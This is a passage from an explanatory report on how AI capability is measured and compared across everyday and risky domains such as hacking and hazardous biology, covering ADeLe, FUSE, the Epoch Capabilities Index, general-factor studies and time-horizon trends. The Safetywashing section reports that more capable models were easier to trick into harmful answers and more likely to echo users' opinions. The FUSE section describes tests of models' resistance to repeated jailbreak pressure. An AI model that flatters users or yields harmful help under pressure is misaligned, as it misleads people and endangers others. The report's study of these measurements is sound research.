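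The ratings also help to predict results on unfamiliar questions. Zhou and colleagues trained a program to use the ratings to estimate how likely a model was to answer a question correctly. They then compared its estimates for pairs of questions, one that the model got right and one that it got wrong. The program gave the correctly answered question the higher chance of success about 81% of the time on new kinds of task and 75% on entirely new benchmarks. Random guessing would do so 50% of the time.

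In principle, researchers could rate office tasks and hacking tasks on the same 18 scales. If the office tasks mostly required level 2 and the hacking tasks level 4, equal scores of 60% would suggest more ability in hacking. However, this works only if a level means the same thing on every scale. As a rule of thumb, about one person in $10^{l-1}$ can solve a question at level $l$, which is one in 10 at level 2 and one in 1,000 at level 4. Zhou and colleagues based this rule on the share of people who reach each level of education. They extended it to abilities such as attention, but have not yet checked it against human results for those abilities.

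ADeLe would show whether hacking tasks draw on the same abilities as office tasks, which would help judge whether progress in hacking is part of general improvement. It has no scale for hacking or office work as such.

The current version can't settle that for today's models. Its questions are text-only, come from benchmarks published by the end of 2024, and don't include long attacks on a network or office jobs with many files. The strongest model Zhou and colleagues tested was OpenAI's o1. Very few questions are at level 5 or above, so the abilities above 5 that they report depend heavily on the shape of the fitted curve, which they pull towards zero success at level 20. The ADeLe Team acknowledges that much stronger models and agents have appeared since the first version and has asked other researchers to help extend it.

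### Scoring against other models

Comparing models with each other requires neither human volunteers nor difficulty ratings. Mythos Preview's 17% on ExploitGym is high relative to other models, most of which solved less than 2% of the tasks.

Item response theory, a common statistical method, uses data on which models answered which questions correctly to estimate the questions' difficulty and the models' ability together. Epoch AI uses it to combine many benchmarks into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index.

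The ADeLe Team objects that such scores depend on which models and tests researchers include. If every model were bad at hacking, the least bad one would look strong at it. Adding a better model later would lower the other models' relative scores, even though those models hadn't changed. Related methods for finding separate abilities behind the scores can miss an ability that all the models share or all lack, because it doesn't explain any difference between them.

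Comparing models is therefore a good way to find out which one leads in hacking and by how much on a given test. It is much weaker evidence about whether that model is better at hacking than at office work.

### FUSE and dangerous capabilities

*FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses item response theory as part of a wider attempt to combine tests of dangerous capability. It tests 12 commercial models in biology and chemistry, measuring their knowledge, their resistance to repeated attempts to get harmful help, and how usable their answers are when they respond.

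For knowledge, they use four-choice questions. The chance that a model with ability $\theta$ correctly answers a question of difficulty $b$ is

$$P(\text{correct}) = 0.25 + \frac{0.75}{1+e^{-(\theta-b)}}.$$

The 0.25 allows for guessing. Each question's difficulty comes from how many of the 12 models got it right, and an ability of zero is the group's average, so a different group of models would give different numbers.

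| Model | Knowledge: biology / chemistry | Resistance to pressure (0–100) | Requests without a usable answer | Severity of answers given (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1.59 / 1.21 | 96.3 | 12.0% | 72.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | −0.37 / 1.11 | 99.6 | 18.0% | 78.0 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.82 / 0.45 | 73.3 | 10.5% | 77.1 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | −2.05 / −4.09 | 65.3 | 0.0% | 69.6 |

Jin and colleagues don't add the columns together, because each has its own units. They do combine the last two, multiplying the share of requests a model answers by the severity of those answers. GPT-3.5-Turbo (69.6) and DeepSeek V4-Pro (69.0) get similar scores because the older model answered every request but with milder content, while the newer one answered fewer requests with more severe content. This measure also rates GPT-3.5-Turbo as more dangerous than GPT-5.5 (64.1), even though GPT-3.5-Turbo has by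 far the least knowledge.

Such results are possible because FUSE measures safeguards along with capability. Claude Opus 4.8 returned an empty reply in 78.6% of turns in the pressure test, probably because of a filter outside the model, and FUSE counts an empty reply as a successful refusal. The knowledge and severity scores reflect capability more closely, but severity is hard to grade. The AI judge scored answers 18.4 points higher on average than human experts did but ranked them in a broadly similar order, so Jin and colleagues use its scores only for ranking.

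The knowledge score mostly measures ordinary science, since only 304 of the 3,773 questions concern specific hazards. When Jin and colleagues ranked the models on those 304 alone, the order was nearly the same as on the full set (a rank correlation of 0.93, where 1 is identical), although DeepSeek V4-Pro narrowly replaced GPT-5.5 at the top. Among these models, ordinary scientific knowledge therefore predicted hazardous knowledge well.

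FUSE doesn't include everyday tasks, so it can't place office work and biological risk on one scale. Its cybersecurity trial covered just three older models, all of which scored above 98% on the knowledge questions.

### The objection about units

*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that none of these scales has meaningful units. It accepts that scores usually put models in roughly the right order, but objects to treating the distance between two scores as an amount of ability. Someone who gets 6 out of 10 on a mathematics test is probably better at mathematics than someone who gets 4, but nobody would call them 50% better. With temperature, by contrast, a rise from 20°C to 30°C is the same increase as one from 30°C to 40°C.

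The essay's best example is METR's time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take on tasks that a model completes 50% of the time. It was 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 for Claude Opus 4.6. In minutes, that gain was larger than all the progress up to Opus 4.5, but it was only about 1.3 doublings, compared with about eight between a one-minute horizon and Opus 4.5. The measurements don't show whether minutes or doublings are the right measure of capability.

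Z-scores have the same weakness, because the size of a standard deviation depends on how much the chosen people differ. One standard deviation in office work is therefore not the same amount of skill as one in hacking. Zhou and colleagues design their scales so that level 4 is twice as demanding as level 2. But by their rule of thumb, a hundredth as many people can solve a level 4 question as a level 2 question, so the factor of two comes from how they numbered the levels.

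This rules out claims such as "the model's hacking improved twice as much as its office work", unless the claim is only about scores on two named tests. Rankings are safer, because stretching either scale doesn't change them. For example, one model might beat another at office work and lose to it at hacking, or a model might beat the median specialist in one field and lose to the median specialist in another. Comparisons with the mean are less secure, because stretching a scale can move the mean past the model's score.

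The essay recommends using concrete evidence where possible, such as security incidents, insurance prices or what people will pay for a better model. Some test results are already concrete, such as the share of freelance projects a client would accept or the share of simulated network attacks a model completes. Each share is meaningful by itself, but subtracting one from the other doesn't produce a meaningful number.

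The share of specialists a model beats also doesn't depend on the scale, and it is probably the most useful figure for comparing everyday and risky skills. Readers can't directly compare o3's 94% against virologists with GPT-5.2 Pro's 74% on GDPval, because the figures concern different models. The first also comes from scores on many questions, while the second comes from single tasks, where a small advantage shows up less reliably. If the same model took similar tests, the figures could show whether it beats virologists more reliably than it beats office professionals, but not by how much it beats either group.

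## How much of a profile is one general ability

When a new model does better at both office work and hacking, both gains may come from an improvement in general ability. Researchers measure this with the general factor, the one statistical dimension that explains most of the variation in models' scores across many tests. If it explained all of the variation, a capability profile would add no information to an overall score, and a higher hacking score would mean only that the model was better in general.

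### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is Epoch AI's attempt to measure that factor with one score per model. It combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*, using a method from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025). Google DeepMind funded the paper and supplied two of its authors, and the index ranks Google DeepMind's models. But the code is public, so anyone can check the calculation.

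Each model has one number, its capability. Each benchmark has two, a difficulty and a slope. To predict a score, the index takes the gap between the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty, multiplies it by the slope, and converts the result into a percentage with an S-shaped curve:

$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)}}$$

Here $C_m$ is the capability of model $m$, $D_b$ is the difficulty of benchmark $b$, and $\alpha_b$ is the slope. As with ADeLe's curve, a model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%, and the slope sets how quickly scores change around that point. But the ECI infers difficulty from models' scores, not from ratings of the questions.

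Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes. The slope is 0.08 for WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, and 0.21 for ARC-AGI. The table shows the scores the formula predicts, including those for GPT-4 and GPT-5.5 Pro at the ECI values Epoch AI lists.

| ECI | Expected WeirdML score | Expected ARC-AGI score |
|---|---|---|
| 126.2 (GPT-4) | 18% | 2% |
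| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 150 (GPT-5) | 59% | 72% |
| 161.7 (GPT-5.5 Pro) | 79% | 97% |

As a model's capability rises from 140 to 150, its expected score rises by 20 points on WeirdML and 47 on ARC-AGI. A model's score could likewise rise much more on a hacking test than on an office test simply because the hacking test has a steeper slope.

Most models have taken only some of the tests. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. Overlapping results still make it possible to place the models and benchmarks on one scale. Suppose, for example, that every benchmark has a slope of 0.1. Model A scores 73% on benchmark X and 50% on benchmark Y, while model B scores 73% on Y and 27% on benchmark Z. With this slope, a score of 73% means the model's capability is 10 points above the benchmark's difficulty, and 27% means it is 10 points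 below. Y is therefore 10 points harder than X, B is 10 points more capable than A, and Z is 20 points harder than Y. The formula then predicts that B would score 88% on X and A would score 12% on Z, although neither has taken that test.

The real calculation estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes at once and allows for noise in the scores. Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%, because scores near 0% or 100% provide little information about ability. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

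The index is general only across the tests that go into it. Ho and colleagues say that their selection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning, and that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would give it twice the weight. The main index includes almost no cybersecurity tests, according to Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, which is why the separate cyber index adds 34. A good fit between the main index and its benchmarks is therefore no evidence that hacking follows general ability. Epoch AI also notes that highly specialised models can get a low ECI while being very capable in their own field. A model trained only to attack computers might therefore look unimpressive on the index.

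### How closely benchmarks agree

Epoch AI used rank correlation to measure how similarly 17 benchmarks rank models. The correlation is 1 when two benchmarks put the models in the same order and 0 when the two orders are unrelated. The median across all pairs of benchmarks was 0.73. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two rankings have in common, so a typical pair shared about half.

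Epoch AI then sorted the benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other, with no separate category for risky skills. The median correlation was 0.79 for two benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for two in different categories. (One paragraph of its write-up swaps these figures and counts 15 benchmarks, but the order here matches its summary, which says that correlations are nearly as high across categories as within them.) A model's mathematics score therefore predicts its coding rank almost as well as its score on another coding test does.

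Release dates can produce correlations like these without any shared ability. The next table ranks eight invented models, four old and four new, from worst (1) to best (8) on two tests.

| | Old A | Old B | Old C | Old D | New E | New F | New G | New H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank on test 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Rank on test 2 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 8 | 5 | 7 |

The rank correlation between the two tests is exactly 0 among the old models alone and among the new models alone. Across all eight models it is 0.76, a little above Epoch AI's median, but only because every new model beats every old one on both tests.

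Epoch AI acknowledges that comparing models from different years can inflate the correlation between benchmarks. METR's time horizons cover models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and almost any test would rank models that far apart in the same order. Fiction.liveBench covers only models released since December 2024, so its rankings can more easily differ from those of other tests. Sparse data makes the problem worse, because some pairs of benchmarks may have only five models in common. If those five come from different years, a high correlation is almost guaranteed.

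Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, estimated how much of the agreement between tests comes from release dates. He took 19 models with scores on five tests of general knowledge, mathematics, programming and science. For each test, he fitted a straight line to the scores over time and measured how far each model was above or below it. The average correlation between tests was 0.82 for the original scores and 0.71 for these differences. Models that scored well for their date on one test still tended to do so on the others, so release dates explain some of the agreement but probably not most of it.

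That adjustment doesn't remove differences in size. Developers release large and small models at the same time, and the small ones usually do worse at everything. Comparing frontier models from the same few months would be a better test of whether their profiles differ. Krakauer made a similar comparison using four tests. The largest statistical component explained 92% of the variation among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among four models from September 2024 onwards. He sees this as a sign that models are becoming more specialised. But the second figure is weak evidence, and Krakauer cautions about such small samples. With only four models, the largest component must explain at least a third of the variation even if the scores are random. Some of the tests were also close to saturation, which leaves few real differences to correlate.

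### What one number leaves out

Those components come from principal component analysis, a method that finds weighted sums of test scores that capture as much of the variation between models as possible. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applied it to the data behind the ECI. The first component captured about half the variation. Its weights were all positive and fairly similar, so it works much like an overall average.

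The second component was barely distinguishable from chance, but its weights had a recognisable pattern. They were positive for tests of agentic work, such as The Agent Company, a simulation of office work (0.42), and negative for tests of video understanding (−0.35), visual physics (−0.28) and very hard mathematics (−0.26). The five highest-scoring models on this component were all versions of Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, so Epoch AI named it "Claudiness". A high score means that a model is better at agentic work, and worse at mathematics and vision, than its general ability would suggest. These Claude models date from 2024 and early 2025, and their successors may have a different profile.

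Ho and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared models' actual scores with the scores their formula predicted. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test. On GeoBench, which requires models to interpret images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better. Ho and colleagues treat this as weak evidence that Anthropic trains more for code and Google DeepMind more for images.

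The first component's share of the variation is less certain than it seems because many scores were missing. Epoch AI filled each gap with a weighted average from the five most similar models. This method assumes that models with similar scores on some tests have similar scores on others, so it can exaggerate how strongly scores on different tests are correlated. The half of the variation that the first component doesn't capture includes noise from prompts, effort settings and faulty questions, as well as specialised skill.

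Krakauer reports that an earlier study, by Ilić and Gignac in 2024, also found one dominant general factor, which explained about 66% of the variation across 591 models and 12 benchmarks.

In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) compared one general ability with other possible structures of ability. They analysed answers to individual questions from six benchmarks, given by more than 4,000 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of freely downloadable models. The table shows four of the six structures they tested. Misfit measures how badly a structure reproduces the correlations between questions. Predictive accuracy is the chance that a structure gives a correct answer a higher probability of being correct than an incorrect one, on data not used to fit it. Guessing would score 0.5.

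| Assumed structure | Misfit (lower is better) | Predictive accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One general ability | 0.06 | 0.90 |
| Six unrelated abilities, one per benchmark | 0.09 | 0.95 |
| Six related abilities | 0.05 | 0.73 |
| One general ability plus one per benchmark | 0.05 | 0.95 |

A statistical model that combined a general ability with narrower ones did best overall. A model with only one general ability predicted answers quite well but missed something specific to each benchmark. A model with six unrelated abilities predicted well but didn't explain why benchmark scores correlate. The 4,000 AI models in the sample provide less evidence than their number suggests, because many are modified copies of a few originals. None of the benchmarks tests a risky skill.

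### General ability and hazardous knowledge

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examines whether safety benchmarks, including tests of hazardous knowledge, measure anything besides general ability. If they don't, a developer can present an improvement in general ability as progress on safety, which the paper calls safetywashing.

Ren and colleagues gave 26 chat models a general capability score, the first principal component of their results on 12 ordinary benchmarks, which captured about 71% of the variation. They then calculated the rank correlation between this score and each safety test. For WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, they reversed the scores so that a higher number meant a safer model. The correlations were −87.5% in biology, −81.1% in chemistry and −86.0% in cybersecurity, so models with more general ability tended to have more hazardous knowledge.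 Squaring the correlations suggests that general ability accounted for about two-thirds to three-quarters of the variation in the models' hazard rankings.

The WMDP correlations are higher than the 67.5% average correlation between ordinary benchmarks, but the two were measured differently. The 67.5% figure compares single tests with each other, while the WMDP figures compare a test with a combination of 12, which is less noisy and so produces higher correlations. The gap therefore doesn't show that hazardous knowledge was more closely tied to general ability than ordinary skills were.

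Differences in model size probably explain much of the result. The models ranged from Qwen-1.5 0.5B-Chat, which could run on a phone, to Mixtral 8x22B, which is hundreds of times larger. A small model stores less information about almost everything, including pathogens. WMDP biology scores correlated even more closely with the amount of computing used in training (91.1%) than with general ability. The link could be weaker among today's frontier models, which are all large, although FUSE found a similarly close link among 12 commercial models in 2026.

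On tests of behavior, though, models with more general ability were somewhat easier to trick into harmful answers (correlations of −28% to −43% with three measures of resistance) and more likely to repeat a user's opinion back to them (−66.8%, where higher scores also mean safer). Scores on a test of moral knowledge, by contrast, rose with general ability (82.2%). General ability predicted models' knowledge much better than their resistance to misuse, which fits the distinction between capability and propensity.

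Ren and colleagues recommend reporting how strongly scores on new safety tests correlate with general ability. The same figure would be useful for hazard tests, because where the correlation is high, most of a new model's gain on the test is probably general improvement. WMDP tests only knowledge, though, so its correlations may not apply to practical skills.

### Four abilities instead of one

An index with a single ability score cannot account for the results of both people and AI models. Most people score almost perfectly on visual puzzles such as ARC-AGI and close to chance on GPQA's advanced science questions, while many models do the opposite.

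A four-axis version of the ECI from September 2026 gives every test-taker four abilities. It includes nine levels of human skill as test-takers, from an average person to a committee of experts. Its formula extends Epoch AI's:

$$\text{expected score} = g_b + (1-g_b)\,\sigma\!\left(\sum_{k=1}^{4} a_{bk}\,\theta_{mk} - d_b\right)$$

Here $\theta_{mk}$ is the test-taker's ability on axis $k$, $a_{bk}$ is how much benchmark $b$ depends on that ability, $d_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty, $g_b$ is the score from guessing, and $\sigma$ is the same S-shaped curve as before. The calculation estimates the weights $a_{bk}$ from the scores, and the developers then named each axis based on the benchmarks that depended on it most.

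| Axis | Benchmarks that define it | Best models compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | WMDP biology and chemistry, GPQA, FrontierMath | Above every human level |
| Agentic capabilities | Remote Labor Index, SWE-Bench Pro, GBAEval | About level with a skilled generalist |
| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI, ARC-AGI-2, visual physics | Probably above average people, below experts |
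| Legacy question answering | Older tests such as OpenBookQA | Unknown, because nobody has run these tests on frontier models |

None of the axes separates everyday tasks from risky ones. Hazardous biology and chemistry fall on the same axis as ordinary science and mathematics, and freelance projects fall on the same axis as software engineering. The axes come closer to separating answering questions from finishing long jobs.

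Compared with people, the best models are stronger at hazardous science questions than at paid freelance work. They score up to 87.5% on WMDP biology, where specialists with PhDs score 60.5%, and up to 80.9% on WMDP chemistry, where specialists score 43.3%. But every model since 2023 is above the human baselines on the science axis, including models too weak to be trusted to run an experiment. The developers conclude that these tests favor broad recall, which gives a model trained on much of the internet an advantage over someone who has studied one field.

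The index has too little data to support firm conclusions. Only 6% of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark have a score, and the average test-taker has about six scores to estimate four abilities from. At first, different runs of the calculation produced two different sets of axes. To get a single set, the developers had to assume that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything, and that each new model in a family is probably better than the last. The second assumption tilts the estimates towards showing progress on every axis, even where a new model has no relevant scores.

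Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups much lower on the agentic axis but explained the scores equally well. In those runs, models are already close to passing all the human groups at agentic work. The comparison between models and a skilled generalist therefore depends on which runs one trusts, and it rests on only a few human results.

The legacy axis is another reason for caution. The tests that define it most clearly were last run on models from mid-2024 or earlier, so the axis may reflect when people ran the tests more than any distinct skill.

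Four axes predicted scores left out of the calculation much better than one axis did. This is good evidence that one ability isn't enough to describe models and people together, but weaker evidence about models alone, because the clearest reason for adding axes was that people and models find different things hard.

The formula also allows strength in one ability to make up for weakness in another, which is doubtful for many risky tasks. Someone recovering a virus needs both knowledge and the ability to complete a long procedure, and more knowledge doesn't make up for a missing step. The developers tried a version in which a test required all its abilities at once, but the calculation did not converge.

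### One ability or many

In its essay on Claudiness, Epoch AI describes two possible worlds, "deep" and "contingent", that would each explain why scores on so many benchmarks rise together. In the deep world, one underlying ability governs how well a model does at seemingly unrelated tasks, so raising it improves everything. In the contingent world, models have many separate abilities, and each improves only when a developer works on it. Scores still rise together in that world because customers want models that can do many things, and developers pay to improve them all.

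AI systems have differed in how general their abilities are. AlphaGo played Go better than any person and could do nothing else. Early language models learned to predict text from the web and then beat specialised programs at many language tasks.

In the deep world, skill in risky domains such as hacking and virology would rise with skill at writing reports, even if no developer wanted it to. Leaving dangerous material out of training would do little to limit these risky skills unless it also limited the model's general ability. A sudden gain in hacking alone would be surprising.

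In the contingent world, risky skills would depend on what developers chose to train. A skill could jump ahead after heavy investment or fall behind if neglected, and a developer could hold one back without making the rest of the model worse. But this applies only to risky skills that are separate from everyday ones. Hacking overlaps so much with programming that it could improve as a by-product in either world, and so could persuasion, which overlaps even more with everyday writing. Skills with fewer everyday uses, such as advising on how to grow a particular virus, would be easier to leave out.

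Benchmark scores look much the same whether models have one general ability or several separate abilities that improve together. Suppose each new model improves by the equivalent of 10 ECI points in programming, mathematics and virology. One underlying ability would produce that pattern, and so would three separately funded teams, each working on one subject. The correlations and the first component would be identical in both cases, and more benchmarks of the same kind would not help distinguish them.

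Epoch AI considers Claudiness a small piece of evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's focus on agentic coding did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Developers' heavy spending on specialised training data is also evidence for it, since they would have less reason to buy such data if general training improved everything. Neither observation is conclusive, because training on specialised data could also improve performance on other tasks. The truth may also lie between the two worlds, as the structure that worked best for Hardy and colleagues suggests.

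Epoch AI proposes testing models on unusual tasks they could not have practised, then checking whether the results follow general ability. But developers rarely disclose their training data, so outsiders can't be sure which tasks are unusual for a model. Tests on which the best models do badly also attract more attention, which could make abilities look more separate than they are. A more direct experiment would train two otherwise identical models, one with material for a risky skill and one without it. If a single general ability determines performance on every task, the two models should be almost equally good at that skill.

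## Comparing rates of progress and finding jumps in risky domains

Test results tracked over time provide indirect evidence on the same question. If models get better at hacking only because they get better in general, hacking should improve about as fast as everyday skills, and a sudden gain in hacking should come with similar gains elsewhere. If hacking improves faster or jumps by itself, developers have probably done something that helps hacking in particular.

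### How a time horizon works

A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled human. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) points out that this isn't how long the model can work unattended. A model with a four-hour horizon might take ten minutes to finish a task that takes a skilled human four hours.

Testers find out how long skilled people need for each task, then fit a curve to the model's successes and failures:

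$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(a-b\log_{10}T)}}$$

Here $T$ is the human time in minutes, $a$ rises with the model's ability, and $b$ is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. Rearranging the formula gives the horizon at any success rate $p$:

$$\log_{10}T_p = \frac{a-\ln\frac{p}{1-p}}{b}$$

An invented model with $a = 5$ and $b = 2$ has a 50% horizon of 316 minutes and an 80% horizon of 64 minutes. Its horizon is therefore about five hours or about one hour, depending on how reliable it has to be.

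Horizons have grown roughly exponentially, so researchers summarise progress as a doubling time. If the horizon doubles every $d$ months, it grows by a factor of $2^{12/d}$ in a year. A doubling time of eight months means nearly threefold growth in a year, and one of four months means eightfold growth.

### Hacking compared with software engineering

AISI measures cyber horizons on self-contained tasks such as taking programs apart and attacking websites. It timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. In this set-up, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes.

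In November 2025, AISI estimated that the cyber horizon was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026, it put the figure at 4.7 months for the period since late 2024, when the first reasoning models (models trained to work through a problem before answering) appeared. AISI describes the change as an acceleration, but the earlier estimate wasn't very reliable, since it rested on even fewer models than the later one and the figure nearly halved in three months.

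AISI also fitted a trend to METR's results on software tasks, using the same 80% success rate and roughly the same period, and got a doubling time of 4.2 months. METR's own doubling times are based on a 50% success rate. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives them as 131 days since 2023 (95% interval 107–161) and 196 days for 2019–2025 (95% interval 162–223).

| Tasks | Success rate | Period | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
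|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking, November 2025 estimate | 50% and 80% | To late 2025 | 8 months | 2.8 times |
| Hacking, February 2026 estimate | 80% | Since late 2024 | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |
| Software | 80% | Since late 2024 | 4.2 months | 7.2 times |
| Software | 50% | Since 2023 | 4.3 months | 6.9 times |
| Software | 50% | 2019–2025 | 6.4 months | 3.6 times |

Up to February 2026, hacking was not improving faster than software engineering. The difference between 4.7 and 4.2 months means little, because the cyber estimate ranges from 4.1 to 5.0 depending on which model is left out. We would expect similar rates if hacking skill mostly follows programming skill. METR's series is the best available everyday comparison for the cyber series because everyday work includes ordinary programming, although METR's tasks also include research work that few people do.

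Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then went well above both of AISI's cyber trends. AISI said in May that it couldn't tell whether this was an isolated break or the start of a faster trend. Adding Mythos Preview to METR's software series shortens the doubling time only from 4.2 to 4 months, but a single model can't change a fitted trend much. AISI didn't publish a cyber doubling time that includes the two models, and its blog listed no newer estimate by late October 2026.

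Comparing doubling times also assumes that every doubling is equally hard. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, checked this using 228 tasks and 26 AI systems from METR's data. They estimated from the data how difficulty for AI rises with the time a task takes humans, instead of assuming a straight line. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

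Claude Sonnet 4.5's cyber horizon of 16 minutes lies inside that flat stretch. If hacking tasks follow the same pattern, which nobody has shown, models' horizons could have doubled almost four times, from 2 to 30 minutes, with little real improvement. This might explain some of the apparent acceleration since 2024.

### Token limits and the longest tasks

AISI's limit of 2.5 million tokens per task probably affects long tasks most. AISI's *More compute, more capability* tested models on seven benchmarks with different computing budgets. It found that the number of tokens a model needs grows with the time a human expert would need, according to The Decoder. Larger budgets raised success rates by up to 25%, with the biggest gains in cybersecurity and software and among newer models. In a separate study with Irregular, AISI found that recent models could make good use of 10 to 50 times more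 tokens on cyber tasks.

A fixed limit therefore lowers the newest models' scores on the longest tasks, and those scores determine how fast the horizon seems to grow. With a higher limit, the measured doubling time would probably be shorter. This makes it hard to judge whether hacking is improving faster than programming unless both series used similar limits. The doubling times of 4.7 and 4.2 months come from different testers with different set-ups, so the comparison between them is only approximate.

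AISI can't simply remove the limit, because models would then succeed too often for anyone to calculate a horizon. Even with the limit, Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt, and none of them takes an expert more than 12 hours. Its success curve must fall below 80% at some longer task length, but the results don't show where, so the upper end of the horizon estimate is almost unconstrained.

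METR's software tasks have a similar ceiling. *The Customer Is the Builder* reports that METR leaves out models with a 50% horizon above 16 hours when it fits its trend. Both sets of tasks therefore became unreliable at about the same time, in spring 2026, when Mythos Preview was supposed to have made its jump. The results show that Mythos Preview did very well, but not how far it was ahead of either trend.

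### Is there a matching series for everyday work?

No one has published a time horizon series for writing, office work or practical advice that matches AISI's and METR's. The closest work is *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), a study by the research group MIT FutureTech. The study tested 41 models on examples of more than 6,000 kinds of task from the US Department of Labor's description of occupations. Workers with experience of each job rated the results from 1 to 9, where 7 or more meant that a manager would accept the work without edits.

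Between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, the best models' success rate on tasks that take people an hour and a half rose from about 60% to above 70%. Mertens and colleagues calculate a doubling time of 2.7 months, which would make everyday work the fastest-improving of the three. But the doubling time is short for an unusual reason, as the curve above shows.

Success in this study hardly depended on task length. The fitted value of $b$ was about 0.27, so doubling the length lowers the log-odds of success (the natural logarithm of the odds) by only $0.27 \times \log_{10}2 = 0.08$. A rise in the success rate from 60% to 70% adds 0.44 to the log-odds, enough to offset more than five doublings of length. Over 15 months, that gives a doubling time of 2.8 months, close to the published figure. With the invented model's $b$ of 2, the same improvement would give a doubling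 time of about 20 months.

The horizons are no more useful. For all 41 models together, the fitted curve has $a = 1.02$ and $b = 0.27$, which gives a 50% horizon of about 100 hours and an 80% horizon of about three seconds. Neither number describes what the models could do, because they succeeded on about 60% of tasks and failed at short ones nearly as often as at long ones. In roughly half of the job categories, task length had no statistically detectable effect, so a horizon would be meaningless there.

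Failure rates are a better measure of progress in this kind of work. Mertens and colleagues estimate that the failure rate halves every 2.2 to 2.8 years on tasks that take 5 minutes to 24 hours. The success rate rose by 8 to 10 percentage points a year. By comparison, the best score on AISI's expert-level hacking puzzles went from zero to about 70% in roughly a year.

That contrast exaggerates the difference between everyday and risky skills, because the researchers chose their tasks in opposite ways. No model could solve AISI's expert puzzles at first, so scores had a lot of room to rise. Mertens and colleagues kept only tasks for which GPT-4 estimated that a model could cut a worker's time by at least 10%, so models already did fairly well at the start. Scores can grow rapidly from a low start outside risky domains too. On the Remote Labor Index, where models also started near zero, the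 best score rose from 2.5% to about 20% in a year.

The MIT data also stop before spring 2026, so they can't show whether AI's performance on everyday work jumped at the same time as its performance on hacking. Answering that requires a measure that covers both for the same models.

### Months ahead of trend

Epoch AI's domain-specific ECI comes closer. Epoch AI keeps each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general index and re-estimates a model's capability from the benchmarks in one field, such as mathematics or software, if there are at least two. A model with a mathematics index of 160 and a general index of 155 does as well at mathematics as a typical model with a general index of 160, but worse than that model at other things.

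These indices can't show which field has improved faster over several years. Epoch AI scales each one to rise at the same overall pace as the general index, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The mathematics and software indices therefore both rise 20 points between those two models, regardless of how much either skill improved. But the indices can show when a single model jumps above the trend in one field.

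In June 2026, Epoch AI used a modified version of this method to combine about fifteen cyber benchmarks into a Cyber-ECI. The benchmarks included AISI's puzzles and ranges, ExploitGym, ExploitBench, and SCONE-Bench, which has 405 smart contracts (programs that control cryptocurrency) that were exploited in real attacks. Most of the benchmarks measure how well models exploit vulnerabilities rather than how well they discover them. To allow for tasks that no model could solve, Epoch AI treated 95% as a perfect score on CyberGym and 65% as a perfect score on ExploitGym. The ExploitGym figure is uncertain, but any ceiling of at least 50% gives similar results.

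To express a model's lead in time, Epoch AI compares its score with a straight line through earlier models' scores:

$$\text{months ahead} = \frac{\text{model's score} - \text{trend at its release date}}{\text{trend's rise per month}}$$

GPT-5.5's general index can serve as an example. According to Epoch AI, the best general score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, or about 1.17 a month. A line with that slope through GPT-5's score of 150 in August 2025 reaches 159.9 on April 23, 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 scored 158.7, which is 1.2 points below the line, so it was about a month behind. GPT-5.5 Pro, the more expensive version, scored 161.7 and was about a month and a half ahead. (Epoch AI fits its line to all the record-setting models, but the result would be similar.)

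Expressing a lead in months avoids some of the trouble with units, because we can estimate how long the trend would have taken to reach a given score without knowing what a point of hacking skill is worth. But the estimate still depends on the trend, and a flat trend can make a small gain look enormous. On SWE-bench Verified, the older coding test, scores had barely moved for almost a year when Mythos Preview scored 93.9%. *How good is Mythos?*, a post on the blog Point Estimate, calculated in May 2026 that this score was ten months ahead of trend. OpenAI had already found that at least 16.4% of the problems were faulty, and Mythos Preview must have passed more than half of those, so part of its lead may come from remembering solutions.

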